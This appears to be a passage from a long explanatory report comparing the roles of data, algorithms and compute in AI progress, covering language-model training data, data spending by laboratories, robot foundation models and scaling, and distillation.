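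Such preparation would hardly affect the estimate by Ho and colleagues, who measured how well models predict Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. Their estimate therefore probably excludes much of the data progress he describes.

Some gains are also hard to assign to either data or algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation. Distillation is a training method, but it works by giving a small model better data.

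Millidge makes an exception for reinforcement learning, which he considers a real algorithmic advance, though it depends heavily on data. He also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more. To compare algorithms with data, he proposed training model designs from 2022 and 2025 on datasets from both years, with the same compute. He said he would bet that the datasets would make the bigger difference.

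### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, published a larger version of this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, his team chose one published model recipe (the network's design and training settings) and one public text corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is a heavily filtered selection from a crawl of the whole web.

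The team trained combinations of these from scratch with five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. For each combination and budget, they looked for the best balance between parameters and tokens. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because the training corpora differed and loss on one fixed text would not have been a fair comparison. To calculate an efficiency gain, they found the smallest budget at which a newer version matched an older version's score.

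At 10^19 FLOP, the newest corpus gave a 12.0-fold efficiency gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Patel's team take the ratio of these figures and report that data contributed 3.24 times as much gain as models. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about twice as much.

### Are the two gains independent?

Patel's team conclude that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus once with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a formula that adds an effect for the recipe to an effect for the corpus. The formula explained 88 per cent of the variance in the scores. The other 12 per cent includes random noise and any gains that need a particular recipe and corpus together.

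The team report a joint efficiency gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years, with error bars from 11 to 20. If the efficiency gains were independent too, they would multiply to about 44-fold. The two improvements together therefore saved little more compute than better data alone.

Score improvements from a better corpus and a better recipe can add up even when their efficiency gains don't multiply. Suppose an old recipe and an old corpus give a score of 40. A better corpus alone raises it to 45, a better recipe alone raises it to 43, and both together raise it to 48, so the improvements of 5 and 3 points add up exactly. The efficiency gain is the factor by which a developer can cut the better model's compute before its score falls back to 40.

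If every model loses 5 points for each tenfold cut in compute, better data is equivalent to a 10-fold increase in compute, the better recipe to a 4-fold increase, and both together to a 40-fold increase, so the gains multiply. But if the model with both improvements loses 7 points for each tenfold cut, its score falls back to 40 points after only a 14-fold cut, so the combined gain is 14-fold. The additive formula can't be used to tell these cases apart, because all 49 models had the same compute budget.

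Data's share therefore depends on which improvement is added first. Starting from the 2019 combination, adding the new corpus first gives a factor of 12 and leaves only 1.25 for the recipe. Adding the recipe first gives 3.7 and leaves about 4 for the corpus. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92 per cent of the joint gain in the first order and 52 per cent in the second, so it contributes more than the recipe in both, though only barely in the second. Its Shapley value, the average of the two shares, is 72 per cent.

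### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment mainly measures the effect of the text's quality, not its quantity. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has more text than that. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, far more than OpenWebText contains, so the experiment probably understates what larger corpora contributed to those models.

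It also leaves out much of the progress in algorithms, because the baseline already included both of the large gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. GPT-2 was a transformer, and the team chose a good balance of parameters and tokens for every recipe.

*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the post on algorithmic progress, lists newer methods that Gundlach and colleagues also did not test. These methods, from the open models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, include dividing a network into hundreds of small experts and compressing the information that attention has to store. OLMo-2 uses neither, so Patel's figure for recipes excludes them too.

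Patel's team also argue that saving compute was not the main contribution of model research. As training runs grow, the weights may start to change erratically, memory may run out, or the calculations may become too slow to be practical. Much of the research removed these obstacles so that developers could use more compute. An experiment with tiny models measures almost none of the benefit of this work.

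The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The Pile, one of the middle corpora, includes court opinions, patents, medical papers and computer code, but it did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel's team think these sources helped little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A coding test would probably have ranked the corpora differently.

The team also acknowledge that the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was the only setting they tuned carefully, and that they did not study synthetic data, which AI models generate, or text that experts write to order. They suspect, but did not test, that large models benefit less from strict filtering because they have enough capacity to learn from poor text without losing much.

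### How web pages become training text

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, shows which steps in preparing text matter most. It applied the approach of the DataComp vision contest to language, changing only the training text. The researchers started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran 416 baseline experiments on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

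Developers usually first extract the text of each page from the surrounding code, menus and advertisements, then use simple rules to remove spam and other unusable pages. Next they remove repeated text, a step called deduplication, which makes the model less likely to memorise passages and leaves room for more varied ones. Li and colleagues compared two methods of finding near-duplicates and saw almost no difference in the resulting models, so they chose the faster one.

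After that, a small classifier scores the remaining pages for quality. Li and colleagues trained one on about 200,000 examples of good text and as many random web pages. The classifier learned which words and word pairs distinguish the two. The researchers then kept the 10 per cent of pages it rated highest. Finally, a developer may mix in other sources, such as books, Wikipedia and code.

The table gives some of the results. Each score is an average over 22 tests, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

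| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extract text with a better program | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| Filter with a classifier as well as rules | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Train the classifier on explanations and answers, not Wikipedia | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| Mix other sources into C4, an older dataset | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| Mix the same sources into the best filtered dataset | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The largest gain in the table came from changing the classifier's examples of good text. The best examples were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Few people would have guessed that these would work better than an encyclopedia, and Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing text. They had to use trial runs instead, and a single run of their 6.9-billion-parameter model took at least 3,700 hours on a high-end chip. Finding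 better data therefore depends partly on having compute for experiments.

A model trained on 0.28 trillion tokens from the finished dataset used a seventh of the compute of Meta's Llama 2 7B. It scored 5 points higher than Llama 2 on MMLU and about the same on the 22 tests, but 2 points lower on the full set of 53. The efficiency gain is therefore around sevenfold, though the exact size depends on the tests. Removing text that matched MMLU questions did not lower the model's score, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation.

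This run used about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, over a thousand times the largest budget in Patel's experiment. Good data can still save a lot of compute at that scale. Datasets that did well with small models also tended to do well with larger ones. When Li and colleagues compared ten datasets, scores at the smallest scale had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 6.9 billion parameters. But they trained no larger models, tested most of the steps separately, and could not fully examine how much results vary between identical runs. Their models were also relatively weak at code and mathematics.

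### How much human text is left?

Filtering improves a text dataset by discarding most of it. The final dataset in the DataComp-LM study contains 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the raw pool. To train on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, a developer would have to go through that dataset about four times.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on the same text several times and excludes private messages, images and AI-generated text. They gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

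The date when training text runs out depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and text. If they choose the balance that minimises loss for a given budget, the text would last until about 2028, when the largest models would need 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If they train smaller models on five times as much text as that balance requires, it would run out in 2027. At 100 times as much, it would have run out in 2025, but the best documented models do not fit that extreme case. Kimi K2, for example, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of the estimated stock of text.

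Earlier forecasts predicted a shortage too soon, because better methods have since enlarged the usable supply of text. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, assuming that about half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers later showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better than curated text, which increased the estimated stock fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from the same text several times increased the estimate by another factor of two to five.

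Progress could continue for a while after developers run out of new text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that making models larger while reusing the same text could improve them as much as an up to 100-fold increase in training compute with model size and data growing together. After that, the gains would level off unless developers found new kinds of data or ways for models to learn more from each token.

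### What laboratories pay for data

Developers now buy data that the web does not contain. They hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult questions and example answers, and they pay for training tasks in simulated software, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. An automatic grader checks whether the model has completed each task. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000, according to a newsletter post by Barber and Denain for Epoch AI. The post drew on calls and messages with 18 people at AI laboratories and the companies that sell to them.

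Total spending is much less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the investment firm Wing VC estimates spending at only tens of millions of dollars a year and expects it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. These figures may be less contradictory than they look, because the first is a plan under discussion and the second covers only suppliers of coding and computer-use tasks.

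The accounts of Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI, give a firmer figure. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 per cent of that, or about $560 million, came from all developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) combined. Over the same six months, Anthropic alone spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

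Mercor is only one supplier. Millidge put the annual revenue of two others, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each in 2025. Even so, laboratories appear to spend several times as much on compute as on bought data. They also produce data themselves, but what this costs them is not public.

Much of the spending on data goes to skilled people. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* that Mercor pays its experts $111 an hour on average and over $4 million a day in total. That is about $1.5 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of its annualized revenue of $2 billion in June 2026. Mercor's chief executive says laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply.

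The amounts developers spend on data do not measure how much data contributed to progress. No language model could exist without text, yet developers have used much of the web's text for little more than the cost of collecting and filtering it. Spending is a better guide to what developers expect to gain from the next purchase.

For individual tasks, the cost of data is much closer to the cost of compute. Mechanize, which sells reinforcement-learning tasks, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that laboratories should buy expensive ones, because a poor task wastes the compute spent on it. It assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times in each of five training runs, using 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, the compute costs $2,400 per task. But $15 looks more like a price charged to customers than a laboratory's own cost. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving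 customers costs Anthropic about 15 per cent of its revenue. At that ratio, the compute would cost $360 per task, less than many of the tasks themselves.

Some Chinese developers now train models with and without a supplier's data to measure the difference, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was of poor quality, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report from November. The report gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a person using software, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task.

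## What limits progress in robotics?

A shortage of varied data about physical interaction is probably the main limit on robot manipulation, the handling of objects. Developers could train language models on text that people had already written, but they have to record most of the movements used to train robots. Sensors, hands and reliability set further limits that more data can't always overcome. Robot models also use much less compute than language models, though more compute might still help.

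### What robots can do in 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed 14 tasks for Epoch AI. For each task, they took the best robot of any shape and assessed its reliability, speed and ability to handle new objects and places. They considered only robots that don't follow a fixed script or a human operator, which ruled out most industrial robots now in use.

| Stage | Tasks | Example of the evidence |
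|---|---|---|
| In production | Picking varied items in a warehouse, inspecting underwater sites | Roboticists put warehouse reliability above 99% |
| Pilot use | Delivering food, transporting people inside buildings | Paying customers, but only in small zones |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | 95% success on T-shirts, 75% on jeans |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Inserting small objects, connecting cables inside a PC, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash | About 52% success on a set of hard tasks that included turning a key |
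| Early research | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture | In the best furniture demonstration, a person did the screwing |

Robots move from place to place more reliably than they handle objects, largely because small errors matter less in movement. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. Robots can pick items in warehouses because the task is simple and the owner can arrange the building around them.

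The main obstacle in much of robotics is transfer, the ability to handle objects, rooms or tasks that were not in the training data. A DYNA Robotics system folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4 per cent success rate, and the company's robots later folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers. But napkins and towels vary little, and no company has yet sold a robot that folds a household's mixed clothes.

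*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives a more recent measure of the same problem. In a simulated kitchen test, the company's model succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts at single-skill tasks and 57 per cent at multi-step tasks that it had trained on. On new multi-step tasks, its success rate fell to 32 per cent, though the best earlier model in the comparison reached only 15 per cent.

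Averages across household tasks hide most of the variation between tasks. The 88% failure rate in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) comes from Stanford University's AI Index. A robot could fold towels all day without a mistake and still fail 88% of the tasks on a list that includes cooking.

### How developers build a robot foundation model

Most leading manipulation systems are now robot foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. One common design, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Xiaomi's model is a well-documented example.

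Xiaomi started with Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that Alibaba had already trained on images and text. Such a model can recognise a shoe and interpret an instruction to put it away, but it has not learned how to move a gripper. Xiaomi therefore connected it to a smaller network that produces gripper movements. This network starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps into a short sequence of movements, using what the vision-language model extracted from the images and the instruction.

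During pre-training, the model is given images from a recording and a description of what changed in the scene, and must predict the movement that caused the change. Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of such recordings in homes, offices, factories and other places. People made them by carrying hand-held grippers fitted with cameras, so this stage involved no robots. Another AI model wrote the descriptions for the whole collection in about two weeks.

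Post-training then used about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from real robots, to adapt the model to robot bodies and to the way people phrase commands. Users can fine-tune the adapted model on a new task with a few more hours of demonstrations. In Xiaomi's own tests, fine-tuning on an average of nine hours per task gave a 75 per cent success rate on four new tasks, compared with 40 per cent for π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Each model had only ten attempts at each task.

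Other companies start with a model that generates video, or train mainly on simulations. All of them expect broad pre-training to beat training from scratch on each task, and some evidence supports this. According to Rivière and Denain, the Toyota Research Institute compared a pre-trained model with single-task specialists over 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The pre-trained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks.

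### How much compute do robot models use?

Epoch AI found that in August 2025 the largest robotic manipulation models typically used about 1 per cent as much training compute as frontier models in other fields. It estimated the compute of 26 models that had handled objects on a real robot, and based the comparison on a trend fitted to the 14 that had been among the five largest of their time. Since 2018, training compute had grown about 4.5-fold a year for the largest manipulation models and 5-fold a year for frontier models, so robotics was not catching up.

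The last column of the table divides each model's compute by the frontier trend at its release date.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of frontier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's robot hand | August 2018 | 2.2 × 10^20 | 7% |
| PaLM-SayCan | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 130% |
| RT-2 | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 6% |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 | 0.04% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
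| Cosmos, adapted to control a robot | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 0.8% |

Among these models, using more compute has not reliably produced better robots. Google DeepMind's RT-2 used nine times as much compute as π0.5, which came out almost two years later. Yet π0.5 gave the most complete demonstration of bedroom tidying that Rivière and Denain found. Physical Intelligence, which had collected data in about 104 homes, says π0.5 also worked in homes that were not in its training data.

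Most of the compute in the table was used to train on data that didn't come from robots. Epoch AI counts the full training history of every component that affects the robot's actions, so RT-2's total includes the training of a large vision-language model. PaLM-SayCan is an outlier because it used PaLM, then one of the largest language models, without changing it. The largest training effort on robot data that Epoch AI could identify took about 10^23 FLOP, less than 0.1 per cent of the frontier trend.

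In other respects the 1 per cent figure may be too low. It leaves out compute used to generate training data, and Epoch AI could not estimate the compute of many models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics.

The dataset ends in mid-2025, but a rough calculation for Xiaomi's 2026 model suggests that the gap remains. The vision-language part of its largest version has 8.8 billion parameters. If that part trained on the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for its Qwen3 language models, the 6ND rule gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 0.4 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a language model released a year earlier, though it excludes Xiaomi's own training.

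### The 100,000-year data gap

In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the shortage of robot data the "100,000-year data gap". The figure is the time a person would need to read all the text that a large language model trains on.

Llama 3.1-405B trained on about 16 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need about 95,000 years to finish them. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of recordings would take just over 11 years to play back, so the text would take more than 8,000 times as long to get through.

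Closing the data gap with robots alone would be slow. Sartor and Thompson (2024) note in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* that data from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, grows only in proportion to human working time. Even 10,000 robots recording for 20 hours a day would need 12 years to collect 100,000 years of data.

But reading time is a poor guide to how much data robots need. An hour of video and movement holds different information from an hour of reading, and much of it is repetitive. Robot models also learn a great deal from text and images, so they don't need movement data to learn what a shoe is.

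The need could also be larger. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) argue in *Teach and Grow* that the number of physical conditions multiplies, because objects vary in position and material, scenes in clutter, and robots in cameras and bodies. If each of these five factors had only ten variants, there would be 100,000 combinations, and practice with each variant separately would not cover them. Goldberg's figure shows how scarce robot data is, but researchers would need experiments to find out how much is enough.

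### How much does more robot data help?

Sartor and Thompson searched 327 papers on robot foundation models and on language models used in robotics for tests of scale. Only 13 per cent of the papers contained one. For each test with at least three measurements, they fitted a scaling law:

Error rate = (A/X)^α + E

X is the amount of data, the number of parameters or the training compute. A and α are fitted constants, and E is the error that remains however large X becomes. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the error falls as X grows. The table shows how much of each input it takes to halve that part of the error, first with the mean exponent and then with the median, which Sartor and Thompson use.

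| Input | Number of fits | Increase needed (mean exponent) | Increase needed (median exponent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 12-fold | 24-fold |
| Model size | 34 | 17-fold | 56-fold |
| Compute | 24 | 140-fold | 736-fold |

More training data reduced the robot's error, but with diminishing returns, and it helped much less on unfamiliar tasks. Error fell as a power of the amount of data, with a mean exponent of 0.389 for tasks that the robot had seen in training and 0.155 for tasks that it had not. Halving the error therefore took about six times as much data for familiar tasks and nearly 90 times as much for unfamiliar ones.

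The compute row is much weaker evidence than it looks. All 24 fits come from a single paper, which varied how many times the model went through the same training data. In any field, repeating the same data soon stops helping, so the fits can't show how much a robot would gain from more compute combined with more data or a larger model. The paper's largest run also used only about 10^19 FLOP.

The fitted formula has three constants, and many of the tests had only three measurements, so a curve could pass through all of them whether or not the formula was right. Sartor and Thompson also dropped the 13 per cent of fits with exponents outside the range they considered plausible, including any in which more of an input did not help. They conclude that performance improves faster with scale in robotics than in language, but they compare a robot's failure rate with a language model's loss, which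 is a different kind of measure.

The variety of the data seems to matter more than its amount. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose results Sartor and Thompson summarise, trained robots on single tasks and varied the number of different objects and environments in the demonstrations. Error fell as a power of variety, with exponents between 0.446 and 0.844, so a twofold to fivefold increase in variety would halve the error. Adding demonstrations in the same places was less useful. A company could therefore make faster progress by recording in many homes than by recording for longer in one.

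### Better predictions and better robots

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports the largest of these scaling tests. It measures prediction error, which is the difference between the movement the model predicts and the movement a person made in a recording the model has not seen. It also measures how often a real robot completes its task. All the results come from the company itself.

For the robot tests, Xiaomi gave each version of the model the same type of post-training and then had it store shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa. The model had been trained on these tasks, but the rooms and objects were new.

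| Parameters | Hours of pre-training recordings | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 billion | none | 26% |
| 5.1 billion | 2,500 | 53% |
| 5.1 billion | 10,000 | 69% |
| 5.1 billion | 20,000 | 75% |
| 2.6 billion | 20,000 | 61% |
| 10.5 billion | 20,000 | 79% |

As recordings increased from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47 to 25 per cent. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.30, close to Sartor and Thompson's mean of 0.276. At the same rate, cutting failures to 1 per cent would take about 40,000 times as much data, or some 90,000 years of recordings. This total is close to Goldberg's figure by coincidence, and a trend based on a few points is unreliable when extended so far. But the calculation shows why more recordings alone are unlikely to make robots reliable.

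Prediction error depended more on the amount of data than on model size, and Xiaomi infers that data is the main bottleneck. On the real robots, however, model size mattered about as much as data. Quadrupling the parameters from 2.6 to 10.5 billion raised the success rate by 18 percentage points, while quadrupling the data from 2,500 to 10,000 hours raised it by 16. With four tasks and a single company's robots, this two-point difference is not meaningful, but the results don't suggest that larger models are useless.

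Prediction error is easier to measure than task success because it doesn't require a robot, but it can be misleading. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that low prediction error did not always go with success, and cites Lin and colleagues for the same observation. A small error may be harmless while a robot arm moves across a table but cause it to fail when inserting a plug into a socket.

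Xiaomi's evidence for scaling also covers only up to about 20,000 hours of recordings. The company had over 100,000 hours, but a limited compute budget kept it from testing with more.

### When a millimetre matters

In a factory, the hard part is often precision rather than variety. Xu and colleagues measured how many demonstrations a simulated robot arm needs as a task becomes more exacting. They kept the learning method fixed, trained over 100 models, and varied the tolerance, for example the clearance between a square peg and its hole. The number of demonstrations followed this formula:

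log N = m/(P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations needed for a chosen success rate, and P is the tolerance in millimetres. The constants m and n come from the fit. The most important constant is c, the tightest tolerance the whole system can reach. As P approaches c, the fraction and the number of demonstrations needed both grow without limit.

For the peg task, c was 2.35 mm. The table gives the number of demonstrations that the fitted formula implies. It assumes logarithms to base 2, the base that makes the formula agree with the measured success rates.

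| Clearance | For 50% success | For 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |

Xu and colleagues trained on datasets of around 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so the largest numbers are extrapolations. Still, going from 10 to 4 mm multiplies the data needed for 50 per cent success by 17, and the data needed for 90 per cent success by more than 10,000.

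Modifying the system changed the limit, c. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c from 2.35 to 3.85 mm, so no amount of data would have allowed that robot to insert a peg with 3 mm of clearance.

Better demonstrations lowered the limit. The original demonstrations came from a program that corrected its aim twice at the entrance to the hole. It almost always succeeded, but these corrections made the right movement ambiguous to the learner. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a program that pushed the peg straight in. The new program failed about half the time at 5 mm, but they kept only the successes, and c fell to 1.27 mm. Counting the hours of recorded data would not measure the human contribution of choosing what to demonstrate.

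These experiments took place only in simulation, and real pegs bend, slip and jam. They also cover only robots that learn by imitation. A robot that can practise and learn from its own failures might need fewer demonstrations.

### Data or engineering?

Goldberg argues that robots need not wait for 100,000 years of data, because conventional engineering, with explicit models of geometry, physics and control, can make them useful enough to sell, and they will then collect data as they work. In 2025, *Science Robotics* also published a debate among leading roboticists, titled "Data will solve robotics and automation: True or false?"

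The case for data is that nobody can write rules for every situation a robot might face in a kitchen. Dishes come in many shapes, food dries on them, and the dishwasher may be nearly full or nearly empty. In vision and language, systems that learned from examples overtook systems built on hand-written rules, and the same change may have begun in robotics. According to Rivière and Denain, every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks uses a pre-trained foundation model.

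The case for engineering is that it already works. Xu and colleagues note that classical control achieved high precision using mathematical models of the robot and its surroundings, and no training data. Commercial robots today mostly perform simple tasks for which purpose-built systems are good enough. An engineer can also inspect a conventional controller and correct a fault. Nie and colleagues complain that with a learned model, teaching the robot to handle one unfamiliar bowl means retraining the whole network and checking that nothing else has become worse.

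The strength of each side's evidence depends on the task. In homes, the main difficulty is variety, and the only robots that have tidied unfamiliar bedrooms learned to do so from data. In precise assembly, a wrist camera or a cleaner demonstration can bring improvements that thousands of extra recordings can't. Goldberg's proposal is most plausible where a limited robot is already worth paying for, as in a warehouse. It is harder to apply in homes, since few people would buy a robot that breaks things while it gathers data.

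### Touch, hands and reliability

Some roboticists think that current robots record the wrong kind of data, because most of it is visual. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a 2025 essay that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch. On this view, a robot can't learn dexterity from any amount of video, just as a person would struggle to learn the violin by watching.

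Recent results have weakened the claim that robots need force sensing for delicate manipulation. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require it. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, after training on more demonstrations.

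However, Physical Intelligence's robots were unreliable, succeeding in only about half of their attempts across these challenges. The robot with the key was about five times slower than a person, and Rivière and Denain suspect that it had trained on those particular locks, because it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole. Touch sensors might improve such results, but a fair test would need to compare the same robot with and without them, using the same demonstrations.

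Other hardware limits are easier to see. A humanoid from the company Figure loads plates and glasses into a dishwasher but has not been shown to handle forks. One cleaning robot can carry a trash bag out of a building but can't tie it, because it has only one arm. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery. More training data would not solve these last two problems.

Slowness is less of an obstacle. Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day, and few owners will mind if it takes all afternoon to do the laundry while they are out.

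Robots are less reliable on long tasks because each step is another chance to fail. A robot that completes each step 95 per cent of the time will finish a ten-step task 60 per cent of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. To finish 99 per cent of the time, it would need to complete each step 99.9 per cent of the time. In the tests that Sartor and Thompson collected, the best success rate averaged 67 per cent.

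### Does compute matter, or does data run out first?

Epoch AI's 1 per cent figure is compatible with two explanations. Extra compute might do little for robots even if data were plentiful, or it might help a great deal if there were more data. Epoch AI favours the second. It reasons that many of the strongest manipulation systems come from laboratories that also train much larger models, so those laboratories could have used more compute if they had expected it to help. This inference is reasonable for Google DeepMind, but less so for young companies such as Physical Intelligence, which don't train frontier language models. Epoch AI bases its belief that data is scarce on the views of experts, not on the compute figures.

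Xiaomi's tests provide more direct evidence that additional compute helps only when there is enough data. When the company trained its model on 2,500 or 5,000 hours of recordings, prediction error fell at first, then rose as the model used more compute to continue training, because it had begun to memorise its examples. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the error kept falling throughout training.

Larger models also need more compute, and they did better on Xiaomi's real robots. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, rolling a ball to a target, more data brought no predictable improvement until the researchers used a much larger network. Success then rose steadily with the number of demonstrations. A developer with plenty of data but too small a model might wrongly conclude that more data no longer helps.

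Compute can limit robotics research even when the final model is small. Limited compute restricted Xiaomi's scaling tests. Xu and colleagues could do only one training run for each combination of tolerance and dataset size, because each run took about 20 hours on a high-end chip. Without repeats, they could not measure how much the results varied by chance.

Another reason robotics uses little compute is that robots must react quickly. A robot holding a slippery glass can't take a minute to respond, as a chatbot can. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the models that control movement small, and small models usually take less compute to train. Xiaomi made its movement network narrower than the vision-language model to increase speed. This limit would remain even if data became abundant, though faster chips would ease it.

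Developers can partly get around the problem by having a large general model plan while a smaller vision-language-action model controls the arm. In tests by Anthropic, general models did far better when they could direct a vision-language-action model than when they tried to control the robot themselves. On ordinary tasks, the smaller model did slightly worse with even the best general model directing it than it did alone, but general models helped with tasks it could not do by itself.

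Nie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to direct a robot without training any model on new tasks. The system turns a few demonstrations into reusable skills, which it stores outside the model. The researchers report a 99.9 per cent success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. Without demonstrations, the system could complete some tasks, but not reliably enough for the resulting skills to be kept.

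Such systems would eliminate the 100-fold compute gap without anyone having trained a larger model on robot data, because all of GPT-6 Astra's training compute would count as the robot's under Epoch AI's rule. PaLM-SayCan had already closed the gap this way in 2022, when it matched the compute of the largest language models, but robots still could not fold laundry reliably. General models can supply much of the knowledge and planning a robot needs, but they learn little about friction, weight and contact from text and pictures.

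If developers find enough physical data, compute could quickly become important. Frontier laboratories already have the chips for training runs 100 times larger than those in Epoch AI's robotics dataset, so they would not have to wait years for hardware.

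## Can compute be turned into data?

Compute can make up for missing data when developers can check cheaply and accurately what the computer generates. A program can mark millions of answers to mathematics problems at almost no cost, so language models can produce much of their own mathematics training data. A simulator can detect whether a virtual robot has fallen over, but it is much less reliable at predicting whether a real hand would keep hold of a wet towel. For tasks like the second, extra compute mostly produces data of doubtful value.

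### Learning from a larger model

DistilBERT, the example of distillation given earlier, shows what a small model can gain from a larger one. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained a small model, the student, with Google's language model BERT as its teacher. The student trained on the same Wikipedia articles and books as BERT, so it had no new text, but it learned more from each sentence. In ordinary training, the program hides a word and the model learns only which word was there. DistilBERT also learned the probability BERT gave to each possible word. After "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", BERT rates "day" and "life" as likely and gives small probabilities to many other words that would also fit.

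Most of the benefit came from the teacher, BERT. Training the student, DistilBERT, without BERT's probabilities lowered its average score on nine language tests by 3.0 points, while leaving out the training on the actual hidden words lowered it by only 0.3. DistilBERT also started with half of BERT's layers, and starting from random weights instead lowered the score by 3.7 points.

The student had 40 per cent fewer parameters than BERT and averaged 77.0 against BERT's 79.5. The gap was larger on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the student scored 59.9 and BERT scored 69.3.

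### Counting the teacher's compute

If DistilBERT used 3 per cent of BERT's training compute, as Epoch AI reports, its efficiency gain was about 33-fold. But counting the compute used to train its teacher, BERT, turns the gain into a small loss, because the two models together used 1.03 times as much compute as BERT alone. The compute per student falls when many students share one teacher.

| Students sharing the teacher | Compute per student (BERT = 1) | Efficiency gain |
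|---|---|---|
| Teacher not counted | 0.03 | 33 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 25 |

A company that already has a large model for other purposes pays only for the student, so the gain of 33 is the right figure for its budget. An estimate of how much compute the field needed to reach a capability has to include the teacher's compute as well.

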